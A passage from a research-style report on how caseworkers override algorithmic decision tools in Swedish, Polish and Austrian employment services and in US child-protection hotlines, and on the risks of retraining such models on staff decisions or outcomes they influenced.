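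Overrides also changed who got help. The model recommended programmes for 16.1% of immigrants and 6.6% of natives, a larger gap than Rambjer's estimates of their job prospects could justify. After overrides, the figures were 15.3% and 12.7%. Caseworkers narrowed the gap almost entirely by sending more natives to programmes, and natives' employment fell. An agency that cares about equal access might accept some loss of employment to narrow the gap, but it would presumably prefer to correct the model's treatment of immigrants directly.

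### What caseworkers knew that the model didn't

The reasons recorded for overrides help separate good ones from bad ones. Rambjer compared people whom caseworkers had excused from coaching against an estimate that 55.6% of jobseekers would find full-time work within six months if left to search alone.

| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | People | Difference in employment rate, percentage points |
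|---|---|---|
| Has some work or will start a job soon | 1,164 | +23.5 |
| Good chance of finding work | 502 | +6.8 |
| Already getting help from a transition organisation | 295 | −16.5 |
| Sits on a company's board | 448 | −17.5 |
| Declined the coaching | 195 | −32.0 |

Caseworkers were usually right when they said that someone had a good chance of finding work. The comparison is rough, because people recommended for coaching had been unemployed for longer than most. But it suggests that poor prediction alone doesn't explain why overrides moved help away from people who needed it more.

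Some of the other overrides weren't predictions at all. The agency's guidelines make people ineligible if they sit on a company's board or get help from a transition organisation, a body that employers and unions fund to help people who have lost their jobs. The model had no input for either fact. A caseworker who followed the guidelines would therefore look worse than the model on the measure of need, even though the agency wanted the coaching withheld. (Some board members may also have been earning money from their own firms, which a measure based on wages could miss.)

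Only about a quarter of the people who declined coaching found full-time work, so they probably needed help more than most. Caseworkers are supposed to consider jobseekers' preferences, but they can assign coaching against a jobseeker's wishes and refer those who refuse for a possible benefit sanction. Letting someone decline may be humane, but it also leaves a person at high risk without a place.

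For *Street-Level Algorithms and AI in Bureaucratic Decision-Making* (2021), Flügge, Hildebrandt and Møller held a workshop with about 35 Danish caseworkers from various public services and interviewed five who specialised in job placement. Caseworkers struggled to understand a prediction of long-term unemployment, and neither they nor jobseekers could see what it was for. The caseworkers were more interested in AI that could strengthen their argument when they asked managers for extra resources.

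Flügge and colleagues also argue that casework is often the work of several people, though the file makes it look like one person's decision. Coworkers advise on difficult cases, and doctors, unions and earlier caseworkers supply documents. An override by one named caseworker may therefore reflect knowledge from people the record doesn't mention, and a designer who wanted to understand it might have to ask all of them.

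### Sweden's new model

The Swedish agency had useful material for improving its model in the 3,161 reasons caseworkers recorded, 86% of them in free text, but these covered only about one in six of the changes in the first table. Caseworkers didn't have to explain the largest group of overrides, in which they sent 10,953 people to intensive support when the model had recommended independent search. Reasons would have been most useful in these cases, because they could have shown whether the caseworker saw a higher risk or expected a greater benefit.

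Caseworkers most often excused someone from coaching because the person had work or would soon start it. The agency already asked jobseekers whether they expected to get a job or start studying within three months, but the answer was not among the model's 26 inputs. The overrides suggest that adding it would be a simple improvement.

Case notes could also have corrected the training labels. When the agency checked files by hand, 20–25% contained notes of a job or full-time study that had never reached the register used for training. The model was therefore trained on data that listed some people as still unemployed when their caseworkers knew they were working or studying.

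The agency replaced the model in April 2023 because it performed poorly. It trained the replacement on all registered jobseekers instead of only new ones, and added length of unemployment as an input. By the agency's figures, the share of outcomes classified correctly rose from 68% to 74.9%, compared with 57% for random classification. Caseworkers now see which facts most influenced the prediction and can override any recommendation without a committee's approval. Rambjer describes these changes in detail but doesn't connect any of them to the reasons caseworkers recorded. She had to read and classify the free-text answers herself.

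### Poland: a power that counsellors hardly used

Polish job centres used a simpler system between 2014 and 2019. Counsellors interviewed each unemployed person at a computer, and the software scored every answer from 0 to 8, according to the digital-rights yearbook GISWatch. The total placed the person in one of three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The Berlin internet research institute HIIG reports that 2% of people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. People in profile III had the least chance of getting help.

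Counsellors could change the profile, but did so in fewer than 1% of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% thought the system should change. This dissatisfaction suggests that overrides were rare because counsellors had little discretion in practice, rather than because the profiles were nearly always right, although a profile can be accurate and still useless.

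*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes the limits on counsellors' oversight to policy, the organisation of work, professionalism and technology. Some of these factors could operate through the profiling interview, where the questions sounded open but the software accepted only preset answers, such as 22 possible obstacles to returning to work. Counsellors had to reduce a complicated story to one of these obstacles before they saw a profile, and then needed grounds for rejecting a result based on answers they had just entered.

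The low rate of recorded changes may also miss cases where counsellors adjusted the inputs. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes how counsellors translated people's replies into the preset answers. The ministry advised them to hide the questionnaire from jobseekers to prevent abuse, so jobseekers could not check the translation. Counsellors could therefore choose answers that led to the profile they preferred, and the recorded rate shows only that they seldom disagreed openly.

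Staff overrode the tool so rarely that there was little to learn from the overrides. They raised their objections in the government's evaluation, but the decisive challenge came from Poland's Human Rights Commissioner, who took the system to the Constitutional Court. The Commissioner argued mainly that parliament should have set out in law which data the tool could use. The challenge succeeded, and the government scrapped profiling instead of revising it.

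### Austria: corrections protected, then deleted

Austria's employment service, the AMS, planned a tool that sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances of finding work, and intended to concentrate support on the middle group. It was using people's predicted chances of finding work as a rough guide to how much they would benefit from support, whereas Sweden gave priority to need. But being in the middle group doesn't show that a particular person would benefit from a particular course.

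The AMS gave its advisers more protection than the Polish counsellors had. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, advisers had to interview the jobseeker before assessing their prospects and could correct the model's value, and the software couldn't overwrite the correction. Each office tracked changes so that managers could intervene if an adviser routinely accepted the model's results. The AMS trained advisers to look for things the model left out, such as motivation, housing and debt. The model also recorded education on a three-point scale, so advisers had to judge more specific qualifications themselves.

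The AMS began a pilot at the end of 2018 and planned to introduce the tool nationwide in January 2021. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, citing the lack of a legal basis and EU rules against decisions based solely on automated processing. The authority argued that an adviser might in some cases rely on the profiling alone, according to the Supreme Administrative Court's judgment (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023).

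A lower court sided with the AMS in December 2020. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned that decision in December 2023 and sent the dispute back for a fresh review. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025) treat this judgment as one of the early test cases on automated decisions by public bodies. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again found for the AMS, because advisers kept full power to decide. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the court allowed no ordinary appeal, though the authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

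The court relied on what advisers were authorised and trained to do, and on the checks around them. Neither Eurofound nor PPC Land reports how often advisers in the pilot changed a result. Polish counsellors also had the formal power to disagree, so if Austrian advisers rarely changed results, the court would have had reason to examine how they worked in practice.

The records that could have supplied the figure no longer exist. The ban also covered storing and processing the data, so the AMS deleted everything it had developed in autumn 2020, losing almost €2.5 million, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. AMS head Johannes Kopf said it wouldn't revive the tool because too much time had passed and it would probably use AI today instead of regression calculations. Any new Austrian model will be unable to use the corrections that advisers made in the pilot.

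## Child-protection hotlines: overriding a wrong risk score

A technical fault caused a risk model to display some wrong scores during its first year of use at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Researchers later worked out the correct scores, so they could check whether staff had overridden wrong scores more often than right ones. This is a more direct test than comparing caseworkers with one another, as Rambjer did in Sweden.

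### From phone call to investigation

The county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help staff decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. When a teacher or relative phones the hotline, a call screener takes down the allegation and looks up everyone involved in a county database that links child-welfare, jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health records. The screener then runs the tool, which gives the report a score from 1 to 20. The screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

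State law requires an investigation of the most serious allegations, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff decide whether to investigate the rest, such as neglect, truancy and parents' drug use. These make up about 82% of reports, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023).

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff investigated about 45% of discretionary cases both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many as its investigators have time for. The tool therefore mainly affected which families staff investigated.

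The first version of the tool used two models. One predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again after the county closed the first report. The tool displayed the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. If the removal model gave a child 18 or more, the tool also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" flag. Staff then needed a supervisor's explicit approval to close the report without an investigation, but they could investigate a family with a low score without any extra step.

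Investigators never see the score, according to a research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). The investigators' findings are therefore a useful check on the hotline's decisions.

### How the researchers reconstructed the scores

The fault was in the live database queries, which sometimes returned zero for inputs such as counts of past events when the true figure was higher. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the inputs from stored records, reran the model and compared its scores with those staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right. Some differences came from records that changed as a case developed, for instance when the county identified a different person as the suspected perpetrator.

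Suppose the tool showed 13 for two families, but one should have scored 18 because a query had missed several earlier reports. Staff who relied only on the score, or overrode it at random, would be equally likely to investigate either family. Staff would be more likely to investigate the family that should have scored 18 only if they had noticed something about it that the score didn't reflect.

An override rate alone can't show whether careful staff are correcting a poor model or careless staff are ignoring a good one. In De-Arteaga and colleagues' data, staff closed 34% of flagged cases without an investigation, while an earlier study cited by the county put the figure at about a quarter.

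### Scores that were too low and flags that were wrong

Staff handled cases well when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. When the correct score should have triggered a mandatory flag, they investigated about as often whether or not the flag appeared. This held even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

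The investigators' findings support these decisions. In the same 11-to-15 range, the county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations where the score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other investigations. This comparison covers only the families that staff chose to investigate, so it can't show how many children staff missed.

Staff were less successful when the flag appeared by mistake. They investigated 57% of wrongly flagged reports, compared with 66% of all flagged reports. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports in a later version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, so the nine-point difference could easily be due to chance.

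The later paper also compared wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. The flag seemed to make an investigation more likely (p = 0.02, above the paper's threshold of 0.01), and investigations of wrongly flagged reports led to services less often. The approval step may explain the contrast with low scores, because it made rejecting a high score more work than acting on a worry about a low one.

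Families whose displayed scores were too low because of the fault had more serious problems, on average, than other families with the same correct score. Staff may therefore have responded to an alarming allegation without suspecting that the score was wrong. That would still be good judgement, but it would be weaker evidence that they could recognise a faulty score.

Screeners could also read about the earlier reports that the query had missed, because the county's data system held the correct records. Staff rarely have this help against a model's errors. Many screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed. When a model has the right facts but weights them wrongly, staff have no other records to check it against. The fault is therefore better evidence of whether staff can compensate for bad inputs than of whether they can correct a badly designed model.

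### Race and poverty

Fogliato and colleagues compared staff decisions about which reports to investigate with a simulation in which the tool decided alone. The simulation selected the same total number of reports, taking those with the highest displayed scores, even when the scores were faulty.

| Reports involving | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
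| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| A child in a poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| No child in a poorer neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |

When staff made the decisions, the racial gap was 9 percentage points, compared with 15 for the tool alone. The gap between neighbourhoods was 1 point instead of 11. Staff responded to a higher score in much the same way whatever the child's race, but they also took other information into account.

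The racial gap was also 9 points before the tool arrived, so staff kept the tool from widening it but didn't narrow it. Later estimates are more favourable to the tool. The county cites one that the tool closed 46% of the racial gap in investigations, and another, from Stanford researchers, that it closed 32%, though the Stanford result was not statistically significant. The Stanford estimate uses decisions from October 2019 onwards, after the county had replaced the first version of the tool. None of these figures shows how large the gap should be, which depends on how many children in each group needed a visit.

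### What call screeners knew

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors at the Allegheny hotline. Staff often had information about a family that the model lacked. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because the report included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Staff closed the report. In another, the score was low, but the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative, and staff investigated.

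Screeners also considered why somebody was calling. Parents in a custody dispute may report each other repeatedly, and each report can raise the next score. A screener who has spoken to both parents may recognise the pattern. In one case, a screener discounted a parent's criminal record because it was more than ten years old and the parent appeared to have started a new life.

Other overrides reflected a disagreement about what the tool should predict. One supervisor objected to high scores for teenagers reported only for missing school. Such a teenager may have a high chance of being removed from home within two years, as the tool predicts, but the supervisor wanted to know whether the teenager was in danger now. Caseworkers in Eiermann and colleagues' Colorado study faced the same mismatch. Developers who treated these overrides as prediction errors could make accurate predictions worse.

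The county told staff little about what the tool took into account, in case they manipulated the inputs, so staff had to work it out themselves. They guessed scores before running the tool, or ran it with and without a family member included to see what changed. Their theories were often roughly right, but one screener told the researchers that allegations didn't affect the score, then added new allegations to a report and saw the score rise.

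Secrecy didn't entirely prevent manipulation either. One worker believed that the allegation categories affected the score and avoided selecting too many if they might raise it unfairly, which is a mild way of editing the inputs.

### Pressure to agree and a box for objections

An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory flags. Staff didn't know whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but felt they had overridden too many flags in some months. One said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Some admitted going along with a score against their own judgement.

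Kawakami and colleagues saw this pressure affect a screener who had said that the score never changed their recommendation. The screener was about to recommend closing a report, but saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead, even though the score was too low to trigger the flag.

The caseworkers who carried out investigations pushed the opposite way, complaining when the hotline sent them families who didn't seem to need investigating. Caseworkers never saw the score, so a supervisor couldn't easily explain that it was the reason.

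A lower override rate could mean fewer good overrides as well as fewer bad ones. The county could have given staff more helpful feedback by using the reconstructed scores to show them which of their overrides had corrected a wrong score.

Staff could report errors when they overrode a high-risk result. They had to explain the override in a text box, which the designers intended partly for feedback on the tool. Staff found this tedious and didn't know whether anyone used what they wrote. When they got a reply, it sometimes seemed dismissive or even hostile. One worker described the replies as "explaining to you why the score is actually right". Some staff stopped giving feedback.

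These are the recollections of 13 people, and some of the replies may have been correct. But in its own 2024 summary, the county acknowledges that some screeners felt it discounted their feedback. Staff also thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, and only four of the nine screeners said they had done the job without it. So the good overrides of 2016 and 2017 may not be good evidence of how staff behaved a few years later.

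### What staff changed in the second version

The county replaced the first version of the model in December 2018, partly in response to an independent evaluation, according to its *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). Two of the changes described in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) can be traced at least partly to staff feedback.

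The developers dropped the model that predicted repeat reports, partly because its high scores made less sense to screening staff as grounds for an investigation. They also recognised that a custody dispute could produce a high score, that the model gave too much weight to the unequal rate at which people report Black families, and that it added nothing useful when they compared scores with children's hospital records.

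They also added the type of allegation as an input. Screeners had long relied heavily on the allegation, and leaving it out had probably made the first version less credible to them. Kawakami and colleagues say it was added because workers wanted it.

Neither change came from retraining the model on overrides. Vaithianathan and colleagues fitted the second version to reports from April 2010 to July 2014, before the tool existed, so the training data could not include overrides of the first version. (The next section covers the problems with training a model on screening decisions.) Staff influenced the design through their general reactions to the scores.

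The changes addressed only some of the staff's objections. Earlier reports continued to raise a family's score in the remaining model, so staff were still complaining about custody disputes when Kawakami and colleagues visited. The new allegation categories were also too broad for a screener to enter a fact such as a visiting relative.

The county also changed the rules around the score. In the second version, high-risk reports, about 24% of the total, went to investigation by default unless a supervisor overrode this with a written reason. A low-risk default, covering 4% of reports, recommended closing a report if the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. By April 2024, it applied to scores up to 12 and children as young as 7. The county says its policies reflect leadership decisions, frontline input and data analysis, but it doesn't link this change to overrides.

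The county's 2024 summary refers to a third version of the tool. The county's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the tool as still in use but doesn't specify a version, so the third is the latest that these documents confirm.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

If staff often depart from a useful score, an agency might do better to make high scores binding. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) examined this idea with a similar tool in a Colorado county (Larimer, according to the Allegheny summary). Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They read out the allegation, looked up the score if it was available and discussed the case until they agreed. They didn't have to use the score or justify departing from it.

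The trial covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its scores shown or withheld, and kept the same assignment if somebody reported the family again. Teams wrote down the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 0.034 admissions per child from an average of 0.166. This difference was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (p = 0.068). A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The improvement was largest among the children with the most severe harm, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

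Teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen better among children with similar scores. When teams could see the score, the children whose reports they closed suffered less harm later. Those reports led to no investigation, so the difference reflects which reports the teams chose to close. Investigators also found injuries more often among the children they visited.

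The teams' notes suggest how the score helped. When teams had a score, they more often mentioned siblings, custody and whether a problem was new. Grimon and Mills think that summarising a family's history in one number freed teams to consider how the latest allegation fitted into it. The notes could also have helped developers understand why teams disagreed with the score, but Grimon and Mills don't report anyone using them to revise the model.

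### Teams compared with the score alone

Nobody in the trial let the algorithm decide alone, because state law sometimes requires an investigation whatever the score. Grimon and Mills simulated it instead, using the children whose scores had been withheld:

1. They ranked the children by score and assigned investigations to the top 30%, the share that teams actually investigated.
2. Where the team had made the same decision as the algorithm, they used the child's real outcome.
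3. Where only the team had investigated, they assumed that the child would have been no worse off without a visit.
4. Where only the algorithm would have investigated, they tried a range of assumptions about how much a visit would have helped.

The third step favours the algorithm, since some of those visits presumably protected children. Even so, under realistic assumptions about the benefit of a visit, teams that could see the score did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was not statistically significant. In a separate comparison, relying on the algorithm alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams' decisions did.

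Grimon and Mills also considered a rule like Allegheny's, under which high-scoring reports go to investigation. They looked at children with a score of 20 whose reports the teams had closed. These children's later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams couldn't see the score, compared with 0.1 when they could. A mandatory rule would therefore have caught many children in danger whom teams missed when working without the score, but few when teams could see it.

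### Why discretion did no harm here

This looks inconsistent with the experiments in which people made a model's predictions less accurate, and with Rambjer's finding that Swedish caseworkers' overrides slightly worsened results. What people knew explains part of the difference. Green and Chen's volunteers had little information beyond what their model used. The Larimer teams had just heard the current allegation read out, and their model didn't use it at all, which made the model easier to outperform.

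Extra knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the Swedish caseworkers met their jobseekers too. The studies also measured success differently. Green and Chen scored people on how well they predicted the outcome the model was built to predict. Grimon and Mills looked at children's later health, which depends on both the child's risk and whether a visit helps. Among the children with the highest scores, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. A team that closes a new report on such a child may be right that another visit would achieve little, even if the child's risk of removal is high.

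Team discussion may also have helped, since a colleague can challenge a weak reason for rejecting a score. But Grimon and Mills couldn't detect a difference in harm between larger and smaller teams, and they couldn't compare teams with individuals because no team member decided alone.

The evidence also conflicts less than it first appears to. The Colorado trial randomised access to the score, and every team kept its power to override, so it is good evidence that workers with discretion made better decisions when they had a score. The claim that they also made better decisions than the score alone would have depends on a simulation, which found a small and uncertain difference. Even if that claim is right, some of their overrides could have been mistakes.

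The result might also change with a better model. Allegheny's second version includes the type of allegation, so it leaves out less of what staff know than Larimer's model did. If developers keep adding the facts that staff use to correct scores, staff should need fewer overrides based on those facts. They would still need to account for facts that no category covers, such as a relative who has just come to stay.

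## Retraining a model on workers' decisions

Allegheny's developers could fit their second model to reports from before the hotline had a tool. An agency that has used a model for ten years can't easily do this, because its records from before the model are at least ten years old. In its recent records, staff could see the model's figure when they made their decisions. The figure the agency uses as the label largely determines what the next version learns from those records.

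### An illustration: 12, 19 and 20 hours

As an invented example, suppose a large group of clients give the same answers on the council's form and each needs 20 hours of care a week. The model's figure is 12. Their social workers judge, on average, that they need 19, which is much closer but still slightly too low. The final award moves only a quarter of the way from the model's figure to the worker's, because staff anchor on the 12 and managers are cautious.

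In the first year the average award is 12 + ¼ × (19 − 12), or 13.75 hours. The council refits the model on those awards, and it now suggests 13.75. The next awards move a quarter of the way from there to 19, which gives 15.06, and the ones after that reach 16.05. After n refits the model suggests

19 − 7 × 0.75ⁿ

so the gap between the model and the workers shrinks by a quarter each time and never quite closes. A council that refits once a year would need ten years to get within half an hour of 19.

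| Label used for refitting | Start | First refit | Second refit | Third refit | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding output | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Final award | 12 | 13.75 | 15.06 | 16.05 | Approaches 19 |
| Worker-first entry | 12 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

If the model's output is binding, retraining doesn't change the model, because every label is the model's own figure. If workers enter their own figures first, retraining moves the model to 19 hours in a single step. This would happen even if the council kept awarding 13.75 hours for lack of money, since the label doesn't have to be the amount the client received.

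The slow climb in the middle row also depends on workers continuing to judge that 19 hours is right, whatever the model shows them. If years of seeing 14-hour packages lower what they consider normal, the model will settle below 19 hours.

A council can speed things up by collecting worker-first entries in only a random sample of cases and measuring how far awards usually move from the model's figure towards the worker's. If they move a quarter of the way, the council can multiply the average change of 1.75 hours by four and add the result to 12, which gives 19. This works for the average of a large group, but not for Mrs Allen in particular, because some workers insist on their own figure and others defer to the model.

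Training on these labels cannot teach the model to award 20 hours, because nobody recorded 20 as the right number. Only outcome data can show where extra hours stop helping. The council would have to find, for instance, that people on 20 hours had fewer falls than similar people on 19, and that people on 21 had no fewer than people on 20. For that, it needs some clients who got 20 or 21 hours. If every award in the file is between 12 and 16 hours, the outcomes cannot show what a twentieth hour would have done.

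### When staff can only raise the figure

Now suppose that another group of clients need 12 hours and the model correctly suggests 12. Their workers' judgements vary around 12 purely through error, with a standard deviation of 3 hours, so about two-thirds of them fall between 9 and 15. If staff can move the figure in either direction, the errors cancel out and refitting the model leaves its suggestion at 12.

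If staff can only raise the figure, half the cases stay at 12 hours and the other half go up by an average of 2.4. The average award is therefore about 1.2 hours too high. (If judgements follow a bell curve, the exact excess is their standard deviation divided by √(2π).) The first refit raises the model's suggestion to 13.2 hours, although nobody had any unmet need. The second raises it to 13.9 and the third to 14.4. Each increase is smaller than the last because fewer judgements exceed the new suggestion, but no refit lowers it.

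The council would see no warning in its records. They would show that staff had raised half of all budgets and lowered none, which looks like strong evidence that the model's budgets were too low.

The Australian Senate's bill would create this situation if it lets assessors raise a care level but not lower it. If an English council's approval rules made increases harder than cuts, its model would instead drift downward when the council recalibrated it.

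An agency can keep the one-sided rule and still avoid the drift by recording the worker's figure even when it is lower and can't take effect. If it has only the awards, it can treat an unchanged 12 as "12 or less" instead of exactly 12. There are standard statistical methods for data cut off at a limit, but they depend on assumptions about how the unrecorded figures are distributed.

### Learning from staff only where they agree

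Outcomes are harder to use than the illustration suggests because of selective labels. A child-protection hotline has no outcomes for the calls that staff close without investigating. Statisticians often compensate by reweighting the investigated calls. If staff investigate one in ten calls of a certain kind, each investigated call can count as ten.

Reweighting needs at least a few outcomes for every kind of call, a condition known as positivity. Experienced staff can violate this condition if they all recognise a certain kind of call as harmless, because nobody investigates those calls and there are no outcomes to reweight.

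De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, treat that unanimity as information. They also want to correct a second weakness of outcomes, which is that the label usually captures only part of what the agency cares about. For example, some children in danger are never removed from home by a court because their families accept help.

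Their method uses staff decisions as labels where staff agree and observed outcomes elsewhere:

1. Fit a model that predicts staff decisions from the recorded facts.
2. Pick out the cases where this model gives one decision a probability of more than 95%, and where staff did make that decision.
3. For each worker, estimate how much the prediction would change if that worker's past cases counted slightly more. Keep a case if many workers' records push the prediction the same way, or if no worker's record makes a noticeable difference.
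4. Label the remaining cases with the staff decision, and label all other cases with the observed outcome.
5. Train the final model on this mixture of labels.

The third step is needed because a hotline's files usually hold one worker's decision per call, so nobody can compare two workers on the same call. Staff also work different shifts and get different calls. If one person handles most weekend truancy calls and always closes them, the first model will predict closure with high confidence, making one worker's habit look like a consensus.

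De-Arteaga and colleagues first tried the method in a simulation, where they could define the right answers. They used real emergency-department patients' vital signs and simulated 20 staff members who decided which patients should get priority. The outcome label was hospital admission, but patients over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. The simulated staff were good at recognising those patients but poor at recognising younger, pain-free patients who would be admitted.

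The results below show the chance that a model ranks a patient who needs priority above one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Simulated staff | Trained on outcomes | Trained on decisions | Trained on the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate for some patients, random for others | 0.796 | 0.544 | 0.858 |
| Half of staff deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| All staff wrongly deny priority to 80% of women who need it | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
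| All staff deny priority to all women | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

The method could learn something useful even from bad decisions. When most of the staff's mistakes on the difficult patients were in the same direction, a model trained on decisions alone scored about 0.43, worse than chance, while the mixture scored 0.86.

The method fails in the last row because everybody shares the same prejudice. The first model predicts with near certainty that a woman will be denied priority, and every worker's record supports that prediction, so the method treats the prejudice as expertise. A milder bias does less damage because it makes staff decisions less predictable, and the method then uses outcomes instead.

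When workers agree, their decisions alone can't show whether they share knowledge or a mistake. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking whether the mixed labels change how often the model selects each group. When all staff turned away every woman, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the milder cases. A large shift is a reason to investigate, but it could mean that the old label was unfair.

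### The test on child-welfare calls

The test on real data used 46,544 calls to the Allegheny hotline between 2010 and 2014. The outcome label was removal from home within two years, as in the county's own tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues kept two other outcomes out of the training data: whether the investigator substantiated the allegation, and whether the county offered the family services. They then counted how many calls in each model's highest-scoring quarter had each outcome.

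The model trained on staff decisions was substantially better than the outcome-trained model at identifying substantiated allegations and families who were offered services, but much worse at predicting removals. Training on a mixture of staff decisions and outcomes considerably improved on the outcome-trained model in the first two tasks and kept its accuracy on removals. This is good evidence that call screeners were responding to dangers that the removal label leaves out.

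The mixture made little difference to the racial make-up of the highest-scoring quarter of calls. Calls involving at least one Black child were 48.8% of that quarter under the model trained on outcomes, 50.0% under the mixture and 51.9% under the model trained on decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they can't show whether any of those shares is fair.

The test covers only calls that staff chose to investigate, since the others have no outcomes. It supports the claim that staff decisions add information to a narrow label, but it doesn't check the labels on calls that everybody closed, the calls for which the method is supposed to solve the positivity problem.

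This method would miss most of the information in overrides. If a worker's decision depends on a fact that the form doesn't record, such as Mrs Allen's nights, the first model can't predict the decision confidently, so the method doesn't use that decision. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that unrecorded facts therefore do no extra harm. But the method also learns nothing from them, so it captures only the routine part of professional judgement.

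All of the calls came in before the county had a risk model, so agreement among staff reflected their own views. In newer records, staff may agree because they all saw the same score. If nearly all of them accept a suggestion of "close", the method will treat this as consensus and label those calls as safe. The new model will then repeat the old one's mistakes, with apparent support from experts. The worker-influence check can't detect this because the influence comes from the model, not from any one worker.

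### Errors that grow with each update

Outcomes can also reflect a model's mistakes. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, consider a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. In their example, the model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and the doctor believes it and gives painkillers instead of treatment. The patient then dies, so the prediction looks correct in the record.

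In their simulations, about 10% of patients died, and the model usually started with a false-positive rate of 20%, so it predicted death for a fifth of the patients who would have survived. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die anyway, and the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the other 900. If doctors gave up on every patient predicted to die and all 180 died, the data would include 280 deaths, most of them caused by the model's errors. A new version trained on that data would predict death more readily and so cause more deaths.

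The simulations used records of about 31,000 patients at a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. With clean records, a model updated every year was better than one left unchanged since 1997, but the unchanged model was better when the model's errors could alter the records.

Ordinary monitoring might not detect that a model is getting worse. In one simulation, false positives kept rising while a common measure of accuracy stayed level. That measure depends only on how well the model ranks patients by risk, and the ranking hardly changed. But the cut-off for predicting death had moved, so the model wrongly predicted death for more patients who survived.

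In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) call this process error amplification, which they define as deterioration caused by updating a model with data that its own predictions have corrupted.

Both papers mainly analyse a worst case, in which staff follow every prediction and every wrong prediction of death comes true. Real doctors don't withdraw treatment because of one score. The simulations show that the mechanism can ruin a model, but a hospital can't use them to predict how fast its own model will decline.

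When the simulated doctors followed the model in only 50–90% of cases, the false-positive rate grew more slowly. The later paper compares a model with a 20% false-positive rate, where staff stopped a random half of the errors, with a model with a 10% rate, where staff stopped none. Roughly the same number of errors reached the records at the first update, yet the model whose errors staff partly stopped deteriorated considerably less.

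This is because a stricter cut-off removes only the borderline errors and leaves all the confident ones, while random corrections remove some of each. Overrides can therefore protect the next version of a model even when staff catch its errors no better than chance. However, the simulated staff never replaced a correct prediction with a harmful one, whereas real staff sometimes do.

Other precautions concern how the model is updated. Keeping the original records in the training data helped, because the model had not influenced them. Training only on recent data worked less well, especially when updates were frequent. Simpler models also degraded less, since they were less able to fit the corrupted labels. One of the most effective measures, though crude, was to exclude from the update every patient the old model had predicted would die.

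Adam and colleagues also recommend asking clinicians for their opinion before they see the prediction and again immediately afterwards, for a random sample of patients. The difference measures how much the prediction changes their opinion. The recommendation comes from research on model updating rather than anchoring, but recording the worker's opinion first would also let a council recover the 19 hours.

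### When good predictions spoil the record

A model's correct predictions can also distort its future training data, because the care they prompt can make people look low-risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) finds that if developers keep refitting a score without allowing for such interventions, the score can end up predicting its own effect or swinging between two values.

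In an invented example, people like Mrs Allen who get no extra care have a 40% risk of entering a nursing home within a year. The council gives extra care to anyone whose predicted risk is above 30%, and the care cuts the risk to 20%. The first model correctly predicts 40% for these clients, so they get the care and only 20% enter a home. The model refitted on those outcomes predicts 20%, so the care stops and the risk returns to 40%. The third version, refitted after the care stops, predicts 40% again.

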